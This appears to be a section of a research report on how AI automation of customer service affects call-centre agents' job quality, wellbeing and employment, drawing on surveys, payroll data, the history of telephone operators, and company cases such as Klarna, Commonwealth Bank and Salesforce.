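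Workers were less positive when AI did part of a manager's job, such as monitoring them or assessing their performance. They often reported more intense work and less contact with other people. This fits the complaints from British and Greek call centres, where figures collected by software became targets and league tables.

In September 2025, Mark Pearson, an OECD deputy director, cited the 63% who enjoyed their work more as a sign of AI's "positive impact on job quality" (Pearson, 2025). Enjoyment is only one part of job quality, though, and more than half of the workers subject to AI-related data collection felt greater pressure to perform. The survey also relied on workers' own judgement of what AI had changed, so someone whose work improved because of a new manager or a pay rise could have given AI some of the credit.

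The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* reports its headline results by sector, not occupation, so a bank's call-centre agents are grouped with its analysts and accountants. Workers in the survey reported better outcomes where employers had trained or consulted them. Hardly any of the agents in the Korean union survey had been consulted, so the OECD's average may be too optimistic for call centres like theirs.

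### Newer surveys in Europe

The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with more than 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers, in 13 countries and a wider range of sectors. *The employment impact of AI*, a brief the OECD published in December, covers jobs and hiring rather than enjoyment or pace. It does not point to widespread job losses from AI so far. Many workers still worry about their job security, although most employers do not expect AI to reduce their headcount soon. This worry makes a job worse even if no cuts follow. The brief also finds a larger risk for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers, groups that include many call-centre agents.

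The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey provides the broadest recent data on working conditions. Interviewers met about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of that year. Henseke (2026) found in *From Exposure to Adoption* that 12% used generative AI for their jobs, ranging from under 3% in some countries to about a quarter in others.

Henseke found no clear effect of AI on whether workers reported that new technology had added or removed tasks. The study compared workers in similar occupations across countries where AI had spread to different degrees. Simply comparing users with non-users could mislead, because workers whose jobs are already changing may be more likely to take up AI. If AI were reshaping clerical work, for example, more clerks should report task changes in countries where AI is more common among clerks.

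The result suggests that AI had not yet reorganised European work on a large scale by early 2024, but it is weak evidence about the mix of calls agents take. An agent whose calls about bills have gone from calm to furious may report no change in tasks.

*AI and work* summarises another study, which used the European survey and an OECD survey of adults' skills to cover about 2011 to 2024. It found that monotonous tasks became more common over this period, but the increase was smaller in occupations more exposed to AI. Rising education appears to have mattered more than AI exposure for some of the changes in how people work. Less monotony would help an agent who is tired of resetting passwords, though the routine calls may also have been a rest from difficult ones.

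*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which used data from over 8,000 employees in the EU, reports that greater exposure to AI at work was associated with slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. Its measure of exposure combined AI systems, automated tracking and software that allocates work, so monitoring could account for some of the association. The researchers had expected AI to harm wellbeing by making workers feel threatened, but their data did not support this explanation. They also do not claim that AI caused the lower wellbeing.

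The software's function may matter more than whether it counts as AI. Henseke cites a Danish employee survey by Holm and Lorenz (2022), from before generative AI, which distinguished between AI that gives workers information and AI that gives them instructions. Workers who received instructions from AI had less autonomy and less control over their pace. Call centres use both kinds. Some assistants find the right document for an agent, while others instruct the agent to speed up or sound more sympathetic. A survey that asks only whether someone uses AI does not distinguish between them.

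AI use has grown quickly since these data were collected. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports that in August 2026, 44% of employed people in a European Central Bank survey said they used AI at work at least weekly. Among workplace users surveyed that June, 56% said they completed more work, and 47% said its quality was better. Neither figure measures whether the work had become less tiring. Henseke notes that Danish chatbot users mostly spent the time they saved on other work rather than leisure.

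### Technology and quality of life in Britain

The Institute for the Future of Work's *Does technology use impact UK workers' quality of life?* (2024) surveyed nearly 5,000 workers to compare their use of workplace technology with their health, rather than asking whether they liked the technology. It measured health with the EQ-5D-3L, a standard questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, with three possible answers to each question.

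People who more often used laptops, smartphones and messaging tools had a better quality of life, while those who more often used wearable devices, robots or AI software had a worse one. The published summary gives results by technology, with no separate result for customer-service or clerical staff.

This is a correlation from a single survey, and the kinds of jobs people do could explain part of it. Wearable trackers, for instance, are useful in warehouses, where heavy lifting may harm workers' health whether or not they wear one. Job type is a less convincing explanation for AI. Henseke, Davies and colleagues found in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that 20% of British workers used software incorporating AI in 2024. According to WISERD's *Bringing work home*, which reports on the same survey, these users tended to be younger, better educated and in higher-paid jobs. Such people are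 usually healthier than average, so one would expect AI users to have a better quality of life, not a worse one. However, the two surveys may have used different definitions of AI, and people with anxiety or poor health may notice intrusive software more.

The questionnaire also measures emotional labour only crudely. An agent drained by abusive callers can usually still walk, wash and dress, and so would lose no points for mobility or self-care. Answers about usual activities or anxiety might change only if the exhaustion were severe. A burnout questionnaire would be more likely to detect the strain of difficult calls.

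Workers who felt they had rights at work and thought their employer cared about wellbeing had a better quality of life. The Pissarides Review (2025), a larger British project that included the quality-of-life study, also surveyed more than 1,000 organisations. Job quality was better where employers involved staff in decisions and invested in their skills. In regions with fewer skilled people and less technology, employers who were keener on AI tended to report worse effects on job quality. The employers were describing other people's jobs, but their answers are consistent with the OECD's finding that consultation is associated with better outcomes.

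### Why the average can mislead

Average job satisfaction can stay the same or rise while one group of workers suffers. For example, a bank might employ 1,000 people, including 100 call-centre agents. If AI writes reports for the other 900, their satisfaction might rise by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. If it also takes over the agents' routine calls and leaves them with angry customers, the agents' satisfaction might fall by one point. A survey of all staff would then correctly show that AI had raised average satisfaction by 0.08 points, even though the agents' jobs had become much worse.

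The Pissarides Review describes a British hospital that introduced a surgical robot. Surgeons avoided some of the injuries that come from years of keyhole surgery, and their morale improved. The scrub nurses who assisted them felt that the robot had taken over the more interesting parts of their job. They still had to be in the operating theatre but contributed little, and many lacked the time or money to retrain.

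Averages can also hide opposite trends for men and women. In its 2024 European survey, Eurofound, an EU agency, found that work intensity was getting worse for women and better for men.

Reporting results by occupation would help, but most surveys include too few agents. If one worker in a hundred were a call-centre agent, a survey of 5,000 workers would include about 50. Even with perfect random sampling, a result of 50% for those agents would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The European survey would include about 366 agents, which is more useful but still only about ten per country. Fewer still would work at a centre that had automated its routine calls.

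Surveys also count people as AI users whether they use it a little or a lot. In YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* poll, 32% of British workers said they used AI in their job, but 60% of those users said it did very little of their work. Only about 13% of all workers therefore used it more substantially. The count of users groups an agent whose whole day has changed with someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up an email.

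Research on AI and wellbeing has so far concentrated on settings other than call centres and debt collection. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of studies of AI in the workplace, counted 87 papers that dealt with workers' wellbeing in some way. Nearly all the evidence came from manufacturing or laboratory experiments, with few field studies of office work in the service sector. India has a large outsourcing industry, and *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) says research is still needed on stress among staff there who handle only the calls AI could not resolve.

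### Workers missing from the surveys

A survey of employed people leaves out anyone who has lost a job and not found another, which is a form of survivor bias. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes an American poll of 1,250 employed adults, of whom about 3% had lost a job because of AI since 2023. Everyone in that 3% must have found work again, because the poll included only people with jobs. Suppose six of every 100 workers had lost their jobs to AI and only three of them had found new ones. A poll of the 97 people in work would show that about 3% had lost a job to AI, half the true figure.

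The same bias can make a call centre seem to have become a better place to work. Suppose 100 agents average 4 on a seven-point exhaustion scale. The 20 most exhausted, who average 6, resign after AI takes the routine calls, and the company does not replace them. The other 80 average 3.5, just as they did before the AI arrived. Surveys before and after the change would show average exhaustion falling from 4 to 3.5, though nobody's job had improved. If the company did replace the people who left, recruits who had not yet had time to become exhausted could also lower the average.

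Following the same people over time reduces this problem. The German panel continues to interview people after they leave a job, so researchers can include them in studies of life satisfaction and health, but not of job satisfaction, since someone out of work has no job to rate.

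## Where workers go when their calls are automated

Payroll and tax records can include people whom staff surveys miss, such as agents who have changed employers. They list jobs, pay and sometimes hours, so they can show whether former agents found work and what it paid, but not whether the new job was less draining. American records so far show little sign of mass layoffs caused by AI. The larger change is that employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, including customer service.

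### Fewer young recruits in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, a US payroll company, to compare employment in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since generative AI came into wide use. This estimate controls for changes that affected a whole firm, such as company-wide job cuts. ADP Research, the company's research arm, named customer support and software development as examples of occupations where early-career employment had fallen.

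The gap has since widened. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of their revised paper, the same researchers put employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations at 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, up from 15% in July 2025. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, leaving about 89 jobs for every 110 there would have been. The original 13% was calculated differently, so it can't be compared directly with the 19%.

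These figures combine all highly exposed occupations, and customer service could be doing better or worse than the average. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with their work. A call centre can use AI in both ways, with a chatbot for customers and an assistant for agents.

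Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. High turnover lets a call centre shrink without dismissing anyone, so the applicants it would otherwise have hired lose out.

Unemployment figures for an occupation can miss those applicants, because someone who never worked in a call centre does not count as an unemployed call-centre agent. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found this pattern in exposed occupations, where employment of people under 30 fell but their unemployment did not rise. Among young people without a degree, about 70% of the fall in new entrants came from fewer people entering who did not already have a job. Some of them may have found better jobs elsewhere, as the optimistic view predicts, but this is less likely, according to the study, because young people have recently had difficulty finding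 work.

Base pay has changed little, so the payroll data show no pay premium for harder calls. But base pay excludes bonuses and commission, so an agent or debt collector could earn much less even if their base pay stayed the same.

It is also uncertain how much of the employment gap AI has caused. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the researchers set up the analysis. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Neither higher interest rates nor remote work would obviously reduce hiring of young people specifically in jobs that AI automates.

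Evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Kostøl (2026) found almost no difference in Norway between October 2022 and February 2026, with employment growing by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that British firms with high exposure to AI have slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

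### Pay, hours and job changes in Denmark

An occupation can be exposed to AI even if many of its employers don't use it, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked Danish workers whether they and their employers had adopted AI chatbots. They then linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation. Their late-2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support.

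Chatbot users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT launched. Their earnings and hours did not change measurably in the two years after the launch, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had ruled out effects larger than 1%. The estimates for customer support alone are less precise but also show no significant effect.

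Early-career employment in customer support fell in Denmark too, but the share of early-career workers did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that these workplaces could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in the early-career share across the 11 occupations. At least three quarters of the decline must have another cause, such as a weaker economy or employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

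The Danish result is weaker evidence about call centres that automate calls. The survey asked whether employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, so it could miss a company whose customers reached a chatbot before an agent. The records also end in December 2024, before much of the progress in voice systems.

The study offers some support for the idea that AI can help people reach better jobs. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's launch. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, and on average they moved into higher-paying occupations. Such moves were most common among people who had become IT support specialists or, to some extent, office clerks. A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar system to someone new to IT support, so a former call-centre agent might be able to make the same move.

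These workers may not have lost their previous jobs, since many people change occupation for better pay. The survey also sampled people who were working in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it could not show how many agents had tried to move and failed. A separate analysis followed people who were already in their jobs before ChatGPT, including any who later left. Those whose employers encouraged chatbot use worked as many hours as the others and were no more likely to have changed occupation. This evidence suggests that chatbots had not pushed many people out of their jobs by the end of 2024, or moved many into better ones.

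### What happens after a layoff

In December 2026, economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). They saw a drag on employment in several fields, including customer service. The count leaves out unfilled vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include some cuts that companies would have made anyway, since a company may decide it would rather blame AI than poor sales.

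Layoffs attributed to AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Goldman considers the larger wave of layoffs delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). It expects AI to displace one worker in 11, and found that companies have historically saved such cuts for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Agents who lose their jobs in a recession would be looking for work when few employers are hiring.

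Workers laid off from AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and younger ones about three weeks longer. The figures include people who lost exposed jobs for any reason, so AI did not necessarily cause the layoffs.

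Many people also take a pay cut. Among Americans who lost long-held full-time jobs between 2023 and 2025 and found full-time work again, only about 49% earned as much as before, down from 62% in the previous official survey. These surveys cover workers in all industries who had been in the job for at least three years, and many call-centre agents don't stay that long. Their shorter time in the job may help them. Goldman found that in earlier waves of automation, people who had spent less time in the job they lost did better afterwards, probably because their skills were less specific to it.

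Goldman also estimates that AI data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend. Few former agents are likely to benefit, because the jobs require different skills, are often far from call centres and end when the data centre is finished.

### The telephone operators

The mechanisation of American telephone exchanges provides evidence over a much longer period. In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The work was fast and repetitive, and up to 40% of operators left each year. Employers wanted a pleasant voice and "a stable disposition not easily ruffled by irritable customers". But operators tended to regard it as a good job, with higher pay and more human contact than factory work.

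Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T converted more than half of the American network to dial telephones, which let callers connect their own calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced what happened to the operators and to the young women who might have become operators. Engineers switched a typical small city to dial in a few minutes, and cities switched in different years, so the researchers could compare cities that had switched with similar ones that had not.

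The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies. This work was more complex and went to more experienced women. AI similarly tends to leave agents with the harder calls. But the earlier automation took over all the local calls in a city, not just the draining ones.

The researchers tracked more than 27,000 operators for ten years each, from one census to the next. To find women who had married and changed their names, they used family trees that descendants had built on a genealogy website. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial with those in cities that did not, using other working women from the same neighbourhoods to account for local conditions.

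| Outcome after the switch to dial | Women already working as operators, up to ten years later | Young women in later generations |
|---|---|---|
| In work | 4 points less likely (7 points for those over 25) | No measurable change |
| Working as a telephone operator | 8 points less likely | Number down by 50% to 80% |
| Type of work | 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation | More secretaries and restaurant workers |
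| Typical pay in their occupation | About 5% lower | About 1% lower (2% for those aged 16 to 20) |

Few displaced operators found another job in the telephone industry or on a private switchboard. Operators who had stayed longest had the most to lose, because operating was one of the few jobs open to women that could become a career. The effects of displacement might look modest because many women at the time left work within ten years anyway, often after marrying.

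A 1933 Women's Bureau report covers 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after they were displaced, the telephone company had re-employed 18 of them, and 33 had jobs in other industries, including ten in shops, eight in offices and seven on private switchboards. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and earned less than before. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find jobs for the women.

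Later generations of young women did better. They were just as likely to be working in cities that had switched to dial as elsewhere. Among those with jobs, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 points and in secretarial jobs by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often took office jobs, which paid about the same as operating, while teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less. Much of the secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as employers finding new uses for women who would once have been operators.

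The evidence for a full recovery is imprecise. The switch to dial eliminated operator jobs for about 0.7% of all young women in the study. The best estimate is no change in young women's overall employment, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the results don't quite rule out the possibility that nothing replaced the lost jobs. They also cover only white, American-born women, because AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

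The automation of telephone operators was comparable in scale to the possible automation of call centres. In a working paper, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) note that operators made up about 1.9% of working American women in 1920, while customer-service representatives made up 1.7% of all American workers in 2017. A big difference is that dial telephones could not do office work, which was growing and took in many of the young women who would have become operators. Language models can do much of the office work that a call-centre agent might otherwise move into.

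The recovery also depended on the local economy. Losing operator jobs did more damage in cities dominated by manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand for workers. Even if people in a future generation who would have become agents find other work, that does little to help a 40-year-old agent who loses a job now.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Companies that automate customer service often promise to move workers to other work. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said these agents worked for outsourcing companies, which would assign them to other clients. If so, the agents kept a job but continued doing the same kind of work, possibly with angrier customers.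 Klarna does not appear to have published figures on where they went or what they now earn.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's focus on cost had lowered the quality of its service. The company began recruiting people to work remotely and flexibly, so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept using its AI assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the new hiring began. Flexible work may suit students, one of the groups Klarna wanted to recruit, but it may offer less security than a full-time job. There is no indication that the new jobs went to the agents the AI had replaced.

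Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. That is about 44 calls a week for each job, or nine per working day, which would justify the cuts only if those calls were very long. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer calls.

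In August the bank apologised and reversed the decision. It let the affected staff keep their jobs, move to another role at the bank or leave. It does not appear to have reported how many chose each option, or what any new roles paid. Those who stayed returned to the same queue of calls, so their work did not improve.

Salesforce, an American software company, made much larger cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in an interview published around the start of September 2025 that it had used AI to help reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of people into professional services, sales and customer success (helping clients get more out of the software). It also said it no longer needed to replace all the support engineers who left.

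Of the three companies, Salesforce comes closest to the optimistic prediction, because these roles could well offer more variety and better prospects. But even if "hundreds" meant 900, the people who moved into them would account for fewer than one in four of the 4,000 lost positions. Salesforce did not say how their pay changed. Sales jobs often depend on commission, so some could earn more and others less. Support engineers at a software company tend to have technical skills that an agent who handles billing calls may lack.

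All three cases rely heavily on what the companies chose to announce. To show that redeployment had worked, an employer could publish how many people were affected, their old and new jobs and pay, and how many were still employed a year later. Remember's survey of South Korean companies, many of which had moved people to other work after adopting AI, also left out these details.

### When a call-centre job is the best one available

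In countries that handle calls for foreign companies, a lost call-centre job can be harder to replace. The outsourcing industry in the Philippines employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, according to its trade association. Many of its agents work at night, to match American office hours, and take abuse from customers, but they may still prefer this to local jobs that pay much less.

Suppose an agent earns $500 a month and the best alternative is a shop job at $300. Losing the call-centre job would cut the agent's income by 40%, and someone supporting a family might not accept that loss to avoid abusive callers. If the extra $200 only compensated for the unpleasantness of the work, as standard economic theory suggests, the agent would be no worse off in the shop. But foreign clients may also be paying for fluent English, which a local shop doesn't need, and the agent would then lose the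 extra income from that skill.

Most of the evidence on employment leaves out agents in these countries. If an American bank replaces agents in Manila with AI, the bank's own payroll may not shrink, and ADP's data will not show the lost jobs. The Danish registers also cover only jobs in Denmark. A business that relies on outsourcing companies, as Klarna does, can easily stop paying for hundreds of agents without reporting any layoffs.

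AI assistants could help these workers keep their jobs for a while. Agents with an assistant resigned less often at the software company whose support staff were mostly in the Philippines, but staying longer helps them only while the client still wants human agents. An assistant that supplies answers in fluent English might also let people in lower-wage countries do the work.

The history of the telephone operators suggests that former agents' prospects will depend heavily on what other employers in the area need. A city with many kinds of office may be able to absorb them, but one that built its economy around call centres would lose its main source of office jobs just as thousands of people with similar skills started looking for work. Local shops and restaurants could also suffer, because they depend on agents' wages. If many clients automated at once, outsourcing companies could no longer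 do what Siemiatkowski expected and move agents from one client to another.

### Strain on data workers

Some of the strain that AI removes from call centres may move to the people who help build and check it. Developers employ data workers to label examples of harmful text, compare answers and review conversations that went wrong. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to label passages describing violence and sexual abuse to help train a system that detects such material. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and some described lasting distress from what they had read.

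Unlike an agent, someone who labels an insult is not its target and does not have to answer politely, so the work requires little surface acting. But agents usually get ordinary calls between the bad ones, while a worker assigned to harmful text may read one disturbing passage after another. Data workers also usually cannot help the person in the text, as an agent sometimes can with a distressed caller.

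The total amount of strain could still fall. Suppose AI handles 10,000 abusive calls and people review 2% of the transcripts. They would read 200, and no one at the company would have to hear or read the other 9,800. The reviewers' labels can also be reused, so one person's work might help software handle millions of calls. But if a small group did all the reviewing, each member could have a worse day than the agents had before, possibly for less pay and with less support.

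Ordinary employees are also taking on some of the checking. In Denmark, about 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described to Humlum and Vestergaard involved reviewing the quality of AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. For a former agent, checking an AI caller's work could be a promotion that draws on years of experience with customers, or it could mean reading the AI's worst conversations all day to meet a quota.

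The employment records described here don't track agents who move into data work, so the number who have done so is unknown. Outsourcing companies that provide both services could find out fairly easily. Teleperformance, for instance, employs call-centre agents and content moderators. Such companies could also compare the exhaustion, sick leave and pay of agents who moved to data work with those of agents who stayed on the phones.
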